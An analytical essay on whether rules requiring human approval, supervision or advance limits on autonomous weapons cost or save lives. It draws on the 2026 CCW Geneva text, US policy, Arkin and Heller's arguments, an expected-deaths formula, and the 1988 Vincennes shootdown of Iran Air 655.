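# Whether requiring human control over lethal force can cost lives

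## What a human control requirement demands, and what it means for a machine to do better

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", though few look like a robot soldier and some use no artificial intelligence. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

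A human control requirement is a legal or policy rule that a person must decide on, supervise or set limits to each use of lethal force. Many governments, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want such a rule to be binding. They point out that finding a target is not enough under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. An attacker must also tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Critics answer that the rule causes avoidable deaths where a machine errs less often than a person, or reacts in time where a person cannot. Nobody can settle this dispute in general, because human control rules vary widely in strength and "errs less often" can refer to two different kinds of error.

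### Approval, supervision and advance limits

The strictest form of the requirement is approval, in which a person authorises each attack. Remotely piloted drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper work this way, releasing a missile only when a crew member fires it.

Supervision is a weaker requirement, under which a person watches the weapon and can stop it, but the weapon can fire without permission. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that many navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and shoots at targets by itself, while a sailor at a console can stop it.

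Under advance limits, a person sets the target type, area and time beforehand and may then have no further part. For example, Israel's Harpy, a small aircraft carrying a warhead, circles over an area after launch, searches for signals from air-defence radars and dives on one it detects.

These forms of control differ a good deal in how many deaths they could cause. A sailor who must approve every shot uses up some of the seconds in which the gun could still hit the missile. A sailor who only supervises uses up none, so this rule risks few lives, but it may also offer little protection because the sailor may not work out what is on the screen before the gun has fired. The effect of advance limits depends on how well someone foresaw what would be in the area. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries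 soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. For that reason the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It would also prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

### What the Geneva text requires

States have argued over these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts wrote a series of drafts and adopted a final text in September 2026. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), shows most clearly what "control" meant in practice.

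In that draft the group provisionally agreed that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep autonomous weapons within international law. States should provide it by several measures:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system may carry out on its own;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
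- keeping it inside a defined perimeter and to military objects;
- making sure that it can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it destroys or disables itself.

Nearly all of this consists of limits set in advance. A person watching the system could meet the deactivation clause, which would be supervision, but so could a self-destruct timer. The draft does not require a person to approve each attack. It covers systems that engage a target "without intervention by a human operator", so such a requirement would amount to a ban on using their autonomous mode. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had earlier asked delegations whether "context-appropriate" control could be indirect in some situations, with the human part coming before the system selects its target.

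The wording changed in the last week of talks. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, announced that delegations would discuss the paragraphs on the human role as a package in an informal session that evening, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory committee the following week. He described a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", along with measures for exercising that control and judgement, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

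The word order in "control and human judgement", the phrase that both the chair and the Turkish delegate used, may matter. "Human" modifies only "judgement", which makes it easier to argue that a machine may exercise some of the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still counted the affirmation of human control and judgement among the report's gains. It blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for late cuts that removed references to predictability and reliability and narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law.

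Governments interpret the adopted text differently. Hours before adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated for the United Nations record that the text does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that it leaves room for autonomous functions within parameters a human authorised earlier. Russia's delegate told the preparatory committee that states should decide for themselves what form control takes, while Austria's delegate told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control. All three countries joined the consensus, so the consensus cannot have settled how much human control the text requires.

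The chair settled one question about coverage by telling delegates that a system falls under the text because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a gun with an automatic mode is covered even when its crew fires it by hand. He also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have selected and a class of targets, such as tanks in general. A weapon that selects its own targets within a class still falls under the definition.

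The review conference that closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 did not settle whether these requirements will be legally binding. It gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reported. The conference settled on the verb "develop" after some delegations refused "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, although 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, had backed negotiations by September. For now, no treaty requires states to keep a person in charge of each attack. Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons as to any others, and any further requirements come from national policy.

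### The American directive and the British debate

US delegations have consistently opposed phrases such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. American policy is instead set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It has no general requirement that a person approve each attack, and what is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation.

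The main safeguard in American policy is that senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The policy exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships or installations against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, provided the systems fire at objects and not at people. Phalanx is the sort of weapon this exemption covers. The policy thus accepts supervision instead of approval where approval would cause the most delay.

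The dispute in Britain concerns a stricter rule, that humans should always choose targets. Defence officials were considering lifting it, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which relayed a *Financial Times* report. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". This argument concerns military disadvantage and is not by itself evidence that the requirement leads to deaths among the people it is meant to protect. How large a change this would be also depends on what "choose" means. If a person must pick out each vehicle, dropping the rule would replace approval with something much looser. If picking a class of vehicles and an area is enough, a weapon under advance limits already complies.

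### Wrongful and missed engagements

An engagement is an attack on one target. It can go wrong in two ways. A wrongful engagement, or false positive, is an attack on someone or something that should not have been attacked, such as an airliner that a crew mistakes for a bomber. A missed engagement, or false negative, is a failure to stop a real threat in time, such as a missile that gets through because the crew held fire.

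With the same sensors and the same time to decide, making one rarer usually makes the other more common. Take a deliberately simple air-defence system with invented numbers. It gives every radar contact a score for how much the contact resembles a missile. Civilian aircraft score 0 on average and missiles 2, and each group spreads around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so no cut-off separates the groups cleanly. If 100 civilian aircraft and 10 missiles come into range, the expected errors are these:

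| System fires above a score of | Civilian aircraft attacked (of 100) | Missiles missed (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 8.4 |

No row is best on both counts, and which one leads to the fewest deaths depends on how many people die in each kind of error. Suppose that shooting down an airliner kills *a* people, letting a missile through kills *b*, and the system estimates a probability *p* that a given contact is a missile. The expected number of deaths is then (1 − *p*) × *a* if the system fires and *p* × *b* if it holds fire. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths only when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). With 150 people on the airliner and 50 at risk from the missile, the system should hold fire unless it is more than 75 per cent sure. If the two figures were reversed, the cut-off would be 25 per cent. A cut-off that suits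 a warship under attack in an empty sea would be far too low near a busy airport.

More information eases the trade-off, such as from a better radar, a radio query to the aircraft, or a few more seconds of watching. The best argument for requiring human approval is that a person may also add information, by knowing something the machine does not. But the person also takes time, and sometimes refuses an attack that was right.

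At a cut-off of 1, the machine proposes attacks on 16 civilian aircraft and 8.4 missiles, and a person decides on each proposal. If this person vetoes nine in ten of the wrongful attacks, but wrongly refuses or is too late for a quarter of the correct ones, wrongful engagements fall from 16 to 1.6 and missed missiles rise from 1.6 to 3.7. The machine alone, at a stricter cut-off that also misses 3.7 missiles, would attack about five civilian aircraft, so adding the person works better than making the machine stricter. If the person vetoes only half of the wrongful attacks, with the same delays and refusals, eight remain, about three more than with the stricter machine. A drop in wrongful engagements after adding human approval is therefore weak evidence for requiring it until someone has compared the result with that of a stricter machine.

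### What "outperform" can mean

In this dispute, a machine outperforms a human if it causes fewer expected deaths among people who should be spared, on the same task and in the same conditions. These people include civilians, friendly forces, and enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Counting correct identifications is not enough, because a system can identify more objects correctly than a person and still kill more people if its mistakes, though rarer, include identifying full airliners as targets.

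A claim that a machine does better than a human has to specify the task. Telling a missile from an airliner by speed and height is a different problem from telling a fighter from a farmer who carries a rifle, and success at the first is hardly evidence about the second. Recognising an object also doesn't settle whether to attack it. A machine might correctly identify the ICRC's bus as a bus but be unable to tell who is now on board. It might correctly identify a tank but be unable to weigh the tank's military value against the lives of the family sheltering next to it.

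Conditions matter as much. A result from clear weather and open desert may not hold in smoke, among decoys or on a crowded street. Available time matters too, since a machine that outperforms a person who has ten seconds to decide may do worse than the same person with ten minutes and a second camera angle.

Whether a machine does better also depends on whether it is compared with a person alone, a different machine, or a person and a machine together. A machine that outperforms an unaided person may still do worse than the pair if the two make different mistakes and the person has time to catch the machine's. The pair may also do worse than the machine alone if the person mostly adds delay. Sometimes the real alternative is no attack at all. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to the operator. The operator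 can then no longer see the scene, so the relevant comparison is between letting the drone choose a target and having it abort. Aborting spares any civilian the drone might have hit but may leave a real threat in place.

When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, the mistake counts against human control only if the machine available at the time, acting alone with the data it had, would have done better. If that machine was giving the crew the wrong identification, removing the crew would not have saved anyone.

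## The argument that the requirement costs lives

The argument that a human control requirement costs lives needs four premises:

1. People make lethal errors, at a rate that someone has measured or could measure.
2. On some tasks, a machine makes fewer of them.
3. Requiring a human decision on top of that machine leads to more deaths than letting the machine act alone.
4. The right way to judge a rule on force is by the lives it saves or costs.

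Showing that machines err less often than soldiers doesn't prove the argument, because a person and a machine together may still do better than the machine alone. Most of its defenders have focused on comparing soldiers with machines, and fewer have examined what happens when a rule adds a person to a machine.

### How often people err

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has designed software meant to keep armed robots within the laws of war. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) bases much of its account of human failings on a US Army survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent of respondents said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone without need. Some 17 per cent thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per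 cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

These answers are disturbing, but the survey measured attitudes and abuse, not how often troops kill the wrong people. Kicking a civilian is also a different failing from mistaking an airliner for a bomber.

Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, looked at mistakes instead. They report that in the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost. Misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. These figures are shares of losses, not error rates. Friendly fire's share of the vehicles lost in 1991 is high partly because other causes destroyed only eight. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many times crews fired at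 the right target or correctly held fire.

Experiments help explain why people err. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) describes a 1993 experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios, each lasting 18 minutes. They could use radar emissions, airline schedules, radio replies and changes in height and speed. The officers paid too little attention to how common each kind of aircraft was, and they remembered more of the evidence that fitted their conclusion than of the evidence that didn't. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees, which suggests that practice alone won't remove these biases. But finding a bias in an experiment isn't enough to estimate how many airliners a real crew would shoot down.

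The legal scholar Marta Bo has objected that nobody can compare machine errors with human ones while statistics on the human ones are missing. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, calls this a legitimate concern. He replies that psychologists have still found ways to study how likely soldiers are to make mistakes, and that armies have plenty of data on how accurately soldiers shoot. Shooting accuracy matters to bystanders, but it is little evidence of whether soldiers picked the right target. The human error rate seems knowable, since a military could log its engagements and investigate the outcomes, but it is much less clear that anyone knows it now.

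### Whether machines will do better

Arkin gives several reasons for expecting robots to do better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. Its sensors may be better than human eyes, and it can combine more information more quickly. It feels no fear or anger, and it need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to bend new information to fit existing expectations. It could also record and report war crimes by the soldiers around it.

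Some of these advantages don't depend on the robot choosing its own targets. A remotely piloted vehicle can also hold fire without putting its operator at risk, and a camera doesn't need to be attached to a gun to record a crime. These are good reasons to take soldiers out of danger, which a rule requiring human approval already allows.

Arkin presented the idea that robots could behave more ethically than soldiers as a hypothesis. He said he was convinced that they could, but wrote in the same article that it was "too early to tell" whether his own project would succeed. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he thought the goal attainable, "but not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow missions during wars between states. The prototype software had run only in simulation. He supported a moratorium until the weapons met international standards. In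 *Counterpoint* (2015), he kept to that position and added that he was not averse to a ban if the technology could not reduce civilian casualties. While in force, such a moratorium would be stricter than most human control requirements, because it would keep even closely supervised autonomous weapons out of use.

Trabucco and Heller propose a way to test the hypothesis. For each rule of war, researchers would list the mental tasks needed to follow it, estimate how well machines and soldiers perform them now, and forecast how much each could improve. This would show which of the two does better in which situations. They try the method on a real case from Afghanistan, in which American soldiers saw women and girls cutting grass and mistook their sickles for guns. The women and girls had used their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers took them for men. The soldiers killed one of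 them and injured four.

To get this right, a soldier or a machine has to recognise civilian clothing, see that the people are cutting grass rather than digging a fighting position, and tell a sickle from a rifle. Trabucco and Heller expect machines to have some advantages, since a machine does not tire and carrying a gun does not make it more likely to see guns. But they acknowledge that machine judgment lagged behind human judgment and that weapons of the time would struggle to recognise objects in dense cities. They conclude only that machines will "eventually" outperform soldiers in at least some combat situations, and say that nobody can settle their own two examples without more research.

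In his solo work, Heller has varied in how confident he is that autonomous weapons will follow humanitarian law better than soldiers can. In the abstract of his 2023 article, he writes that this is "only a matter of time". In the conclusion, he calls it hard to rule out at one point and "highly likely" at another. By 2025 he was calling it a prediction that could be wrong. He thinks machines may soon do better than soldiers in the air and at sea, but that close fighting in cities may not suit them for decades, if ever. He also holds that any state wanting to use such a weapon bears the burden of proving that the weapon follows the law at least as well as soldiers would in the situation at hand.

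Schwarz and Renic (2025), among the critics Heller was answering, object in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that developers build and test autonomous systems on limited and sometimes artificial data, and that the results are inherently unpredictable. Heller replies that soldiers can't train for every situation either, and that no exercise can give them a realistic fear of death, whereas a machine can train far more often and has no fear to prepare for. This is a good answer about fear. But a machine still needs to train with realistic smoke, decoys and crowds, and against an enemy who is trying to fool it, and it isn't obvious that a test range can supply those any better for machines than for people.

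The main government statement of this optimism is the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks. Pointing out that automation may reduce car accidents and improve medical diagnosis, it asks states to consider that it could save lives in war too. It lists five ways:

- munitions that destroy or disable themselves after a set time;
- software that helps commanders notice civilians;
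- better estimates of what an attack will do;
- automatic identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets;
- less need for troops to fire at once in self-defence.

The paper concludes that states should encourage such innovation and not "stigmatize or ban" it. American delegates presented the same list again in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) and suggested that the expert group start a catalogue of examples.

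Most of the paper's examples are compatible with human approval. One is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. Those bombs were more accurate, but people still chose the target. Defensive guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells are a stronger example, because a delay for approval could kill the people underneath. But the benefit the United States names is that these guns give commanders more time to work out a considered response. The paper therefore supports the claim that automation can save lives, but it doesn't argue that requiring a human decision costs lives.

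### When approval costs lives

Heller argues most directly that the human decision itself does harm. He criticizes a demanding form of "meaningful human control", which requires a person to understand the whole target area, have enough time to deliberate and be able to abort the attack. He gives three reasons why people can't do this well. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The second is undertrust, in which people disregard a machine that is right. The third is attention. Someone who watches a screen constantly becomes overloaded, while someone who relaxes until the machine picks a target is likely to make mistakes when suddenly called on.

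How much harm the requirement does depends on how often the machine and the person make mistakes, and how many people each mistake kills. Suppose *H* hostile and *N* harmless contacts come within range. The machine fails to attack a share *m* of the hostile ones and wrongly attacks a share *f* of the harmless ones. If a person must approve each attack, their doubt or delay prevents a share *d* of the correct attacks, but they also stop a share *c* of the wrong ones. Each missed attack on a hostile contact results in *Lm* deaths on average, and each attack on a harmless one results in *Lw*.

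Acting alone, the machine would correctly attack *H*(1 − *m*) hostile contacts, so approval loses *H*(1 − *m*)*d* of these engagements. The machine would wrongly attack *Nf* harmless contacts, so approval prevents *Nfc* of those. Multiplying each by the deaths involved, approval costs lives when:

*H*(1 − *m*)*d* × *Lm* > *Nfc* × *Lw*

In an invented example, a machine faces 100 missiles and 900 harmless aircraft over a campaign. It misses 5 per cent of the missiles and attacks 1 per cent of the harmless aircraft. Human control prevents 4 per cent of its correct attacks and 40 per cent of its mistaken ones.

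| | Missiles missed (of 100) | Harmless aircraft attacked (of 900) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine alone | 5 | 9 |
| Machine with human approval | 8.8 | 5.4 |

Requiring human approval prevents 3.8 right engagements and 3.6 wrong ones. Because these numbers are so close, whether the requirement increases deaths overall depends almost entirely on how many people die when a right engagement is blocked and how many die when a wrong one goes ahead.

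Suppose the harmless aircraft are airliners with 150 people on board, and each missile that gets through kills 20 people on a small patrol ship. Approval prevents 540 deaths on airliners (3.6 × 150) and causes 76 on ships (3.8 × 20), so it saves 464 lives. Now suppose the harmless aircraft are light planes carrying two people each, and each missile that gets through kills 300 people on a crowded ship. Approval then prevents about 7 deaths and causes 1,140. The machine performs the same in both cases, and so does the person. If the harmless aircraft are airliners and the ship is crowded, approval still causes more deaths than it prevents, because each hit kills 300 people and the break-even point is about 142.

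Approval is also worth much more when there are many harmless aircraft in the sky. With 9,000 harmless aircraft instead of 900, it would prevent 36 wrongful engagements and still lose only 3.8 correct ones. With 100, it would prevent only 0.4 wrongful engagements.

The formula doesn't include how often a person would err without the machine. Evidence about tired or frightened soldiers, however strong, therefore can't by itself show that approval leads to more deaths. It is relevant only if it helps us estimate *c* and *d*, whose values have to come from experiments and service records of people checking machines.

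The formula also separates two problems that Heller presents together. Automation bias lowers *c*, because the person approves the machine's mistakes. But a person who approves everything immediately also has a *d* of zero, so the result is the same as if the machine had acted alone. Automation bias can therefore make approval useless, but approval can cost lives only if there is undertrust or delay.

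Heller's argument gets stronger as machines improve. If the machine's false-attack rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, approval would prevent only 0.36 wrongful engagements and would still lose 3.8 correct ones. It would then save lives only if a wrongful engagement killed more than ten times as many people as a missed one. Heller adds that people check reliable machines less carefully, which would reduce the benefit further. However, people who trust a machine more would probably also refuse fewer of its correct proposals, so *d* may fall.

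Heller says that we want people in the loop if we can't trust the weapon and out of it if we can. But the example shows that trust in the weapon isn't enough to decide whether people should be in the loop, since requiring approval for the same machine saved lives in one case and led to more deaths in the other.

The calculation simplifies in ways that could favour either side. It assumes that the person can only veto, whereas a real crew might spot a missile that the machine missed. It treats all wrongful engagements alike, though a person may be better at recognising a scheduled airliner than a light plane. If so, the vetoes would save more lives than the average suggests. It also keeps the machine's settings fixed, so it doesn't compare the human veto with a stricter machine.

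*Lm* is often very hard to estimate in a planned attack. If a drone fails to destroy a parked tank, the tank may kill someone next week, be destroyed first by another weapon, or never fire again. But if a missile gets past a ship's gun, people on the ship may die within seconds. The argument against requiring human approval is therefore most convincing for defence against an attack already under way.

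Weaker forms of control change the numbers. Under supervision, *d* should be close to zero, but *c* will probably be low too. Advance limits change which contacts the weapon can attack. Barring it from attacking anything in an air corridor removes many harmless aircraft from *N*, but also any missile that comes down the same corridor.

Heller accepts what he calls "meaningful human certification", which is close to setting limits in advance. Before an attack, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and confirm that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. He prefers this because they decide calmly, away from the fighting. His objections therefore apply much less to the Geneva text, which mostly sets limits in advance, than to a rule requiring approval of every shot.

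Arkin does not go as far as Heller. In 2015 he wanted autonomous weapons to work alongside soldiers and to have overrides that humans could use while the weapon was running. American policy papers do not go that far either. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) says the key issue is making sure machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and it repeats the Pentagon directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

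### Which deaths to count

Many people on both sides accept that lives matter a great deal in judging the requirement. If machines become better than soldiers at following the law, Trabucco and Heller write, a ban would be "a deliberate decision to prefer more death to less death". Arkin thinks there may then be a moral imperative to use the machines. Heller quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a critic of autonomous weapons, who grants that there would be a strong case for them if they killed fewer noncombatants, whatever other ethical concerns remained. Others reject the premise. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), for example, opposes these weapons even if they outperform people.

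Accepting the premise doesn't settle how to count the lives lost or saved. Heller measures success by compliance with humanitarian law because he assumes that better compliance means fewer civilian deaths and less needless suffering among combatants. He admits that this isn't self-evident, because the law also authorises violence. It allows some civilian deaths when the military gain is large enough. A machine that never broke the rules but found ten times as many lawful targets could kill more civilians than a less capable force that sometimes broke them.

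The number of lives lost also depends on whether autonomous weapons make wars more frequent. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be quicker to fight, and Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to the weapons. He even thinks critics understate it, because public support for a war also falls when foreign civilians die, and more accurate weapons would weaken that restraint too. If a rule should be judged by the lives it saves, any lives it saves by preventing wars should count.

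Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, reject that way of counting. Their 2013 essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* favours applying the existing laws of war to these weapons rather than banning them. In a passage that Heller quotes, they say that giving up available protections for civilians or soldiers, for fear that the protections would make leaders too ready to go to war, amounts to holding the people in danger "as hostages". They also note that the same worry applies to any technology that makes war safer for either group.

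This is a serious objection to using people as a means of putting pressure on politicians, and it would hold even if the pressure prevented enough wars to save more lives overall. Someone who makes it is therefore no longer judging the rule purely by how many lives it saves. The objection also depends on the word "available", because Anderson and Waxman can accuse a state of withholding protection only if the machine would have protected someone. Arkin treats that as a hypothesis and Heller treats it as a prediction.

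### The counterfactual test

Nobody has all the numbers for the formula, so much of the debate relies on incidents in which people killed the wrong target. Under the counterfactual test, such an incident counts as evidence only if the machine available at the time would have done better alone. That machine must be one the forces involved had or could have fielded, with the settings and data it would have had, including any mistakes people had already entered.

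The article *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* applies a much easier test to the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015. It claims that an autonomous drone built to Arkin's design "simply would not have fired at the hospital". The design blocks an attack unless every programmed rule allows it, and the rules would typically include the coordinates of protected buildings. The drone might also have recognised a red cross or red crescent if the building had displayed one. But this drone did not exist in 2015, so the case fails the counterfactual test. Even if it had existed, a list of forbidden targets and software that blocks attacks on them would have spared the hospital. A military can give a human crew that software to block their attacks without letting it start any.

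The example of the grass-cutters in Afghanistan also fails the test. American forces had no weapon that could tell a sickle from a rifle and decide alone whether to shoot. The grass-cutters' deaths are evidence that soldiers make terrible mistakes, and perhaps a reason to do the research that Trabucco and Heller want, but they are not evidence that requiring human control caused any deaths.

Even incidents that pass the test can mislead if someone simply adds them up. When a crew wrongly shoots down an airliner, there is wreckage and an investigation, but an operator who correctly refuses a machine's proposal to shoot one down may leave no public record. A collection of famous disasters will therefore tend to make *c* look smaller than it is.

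The best-known incident in this debate occurred in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin attributes it partly to scenario fulfilment. Heller cites it as an example of undertrust, because the crew disregarded information from the ship's Aegis combat system that the aircraft was climbing, not descending. Both writers blame the crew, but their explanations don't establish whether Aegis alone would have held its fire, since a system can measure an aircraft's height correctly without identifying it as an airliner.

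## Errors people have made in air defence

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The case is unusually good evidence about human error because the ship's Aegis system recorded what its radar measured and what most of the operators had on their consoles. Investigators could compare these recordings with the crew's testimony, which is rarely possible after a soldier shoots the wrong person.

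### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

The airliner took off at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, while the Vincennes and a frigate were firing on Iranian gunboats. One of the boats had earlier fired near the cruiser's helicopter. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), written by the director of the US Navy's history office, adds that the Vincennes had followed the boats into Iranian waters and that the shots near the helicopter were probably a warning. Bandar Abbas airport served both civilian and military aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

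Rear Admiral Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), reconstructs the next seven minutes from the tapes and the crew's recollections. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What the tapes show | What the crew reported or later recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, replying with a code in the civilian mode | An operator labels the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
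| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | A check of the airline schedule finds no matching flight |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian mode only | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a "possible F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | An officer tells the task force commander that an F-14 is approaching; another calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | Several operators recall the altitude falling |
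| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | The captain's air-warfare adviser hears repeated reports of a descent |
| 10:24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The identification supervisor recalls 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots |

The ship fired its first missile when the airliner was 10 miles away. The missile hit 8 miles from the ship at 13,500 feet, while the aircraft was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor.

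The false F-14 report came from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, the mode civilian aircraft use. The identification supervisor also saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty explains that the supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His equipment stayed set to receive replies from around the airfield while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the Mode II reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

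After that, much of what the crew saw seemed to fit an F-14. The aircraft was heading straight for the ship and did not answer radio warnings. It was also three or four miles from the centre of its corridor, and the crew was used to seeing airliners fly near the centre. Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew ran the battle.

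Rogers relied on the adviser beside him to follow the aircraft. The adviser relied on a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, who kept calling out reports over the ship's voice circuit and was shouting by the end. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, reviewed the findings and noted that a glance at the adviser's own console would have shown the altitude rising. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the case thought that once the coordinator was convinced he was dealing with an F-14, he might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Arkin attributes the disaster to this "scenario fulfilment".

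There are other explanations for the reports of a descent. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have called out only the aircraft's falling range, which others took for altitude, or might have mixed up the two figures himself. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, defends an account that came from Rogers. The Vincennes had first tracked the airliner under the number 4474. Its computer then adopted 4131, the number used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and 4474 passed to an American naval aircraft that was descending towards a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone told him it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the other aircraft.

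The tapes give this account some support. At 10:22 an operator selected 4474 for five seconds and would have seen the details of an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Some of the crew remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, though the airliner's recorded speed never rose above 385 knots. But Fogarty found no duplicate numbers on the data link between the ships and concluded that no mix-up had occurred there. Dotterway also relied partly on interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer.

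Nobody taped the crew's internal voice circuits, so part of the gap may come from what people remembered rather than what they reported at the time. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to the falling wreck 33 seconds after the missile hit. The ship's radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, so some operators were evidently reading out the right numbers in the same minutes that others believed the aircraft was descending.

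### Whether Aegis alone would have held fire

Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude and IFF code correctly, but it could not determine whether the aircraft was about to attack. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Its radar operators could not tell how big a contact was. Even accurate data would not have ruled out an attack, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed civilian routes and used every IFF mode, including the civilian one.

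The three senior officers disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. Crowe doubted that the report of a descent had decided whether Rogers fired. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the system's data, he "might not have engaged". This is the best support in the case for critics of human control, but in Fogarty's scenario a captain with accurate information, rather than a machine, still makes the decision.

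A machine's response to Flight 655 would have depended on the rule it was given. At 10:21 an officer on the Vincennes told the task force commander that the ship intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. A machine with that rule would have shot down the airliner about a minute and a half earlier than the crew did. Rogers let the aircraft come closer because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. A machine that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655, but it would have ignored an attacker flying level. After the disaster, Fogarty recommended warning Iran that American forces would presume fixed-wing aircraft crossing the Gulf harmless only if they flew above 25,000 feet. A machine with that setting would have treated Flight 655 as suspect throughout its flight.

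Some of the danger to the airliner came from a deliberate choice about the threshold for firing. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) recounts that the United States loosened its rules of engagement after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 and killed 37 sailors. Commanders no longer had any doubt that they could fire first. An automatic system in the Gulf would presumably have been set to follow the same looser rules.

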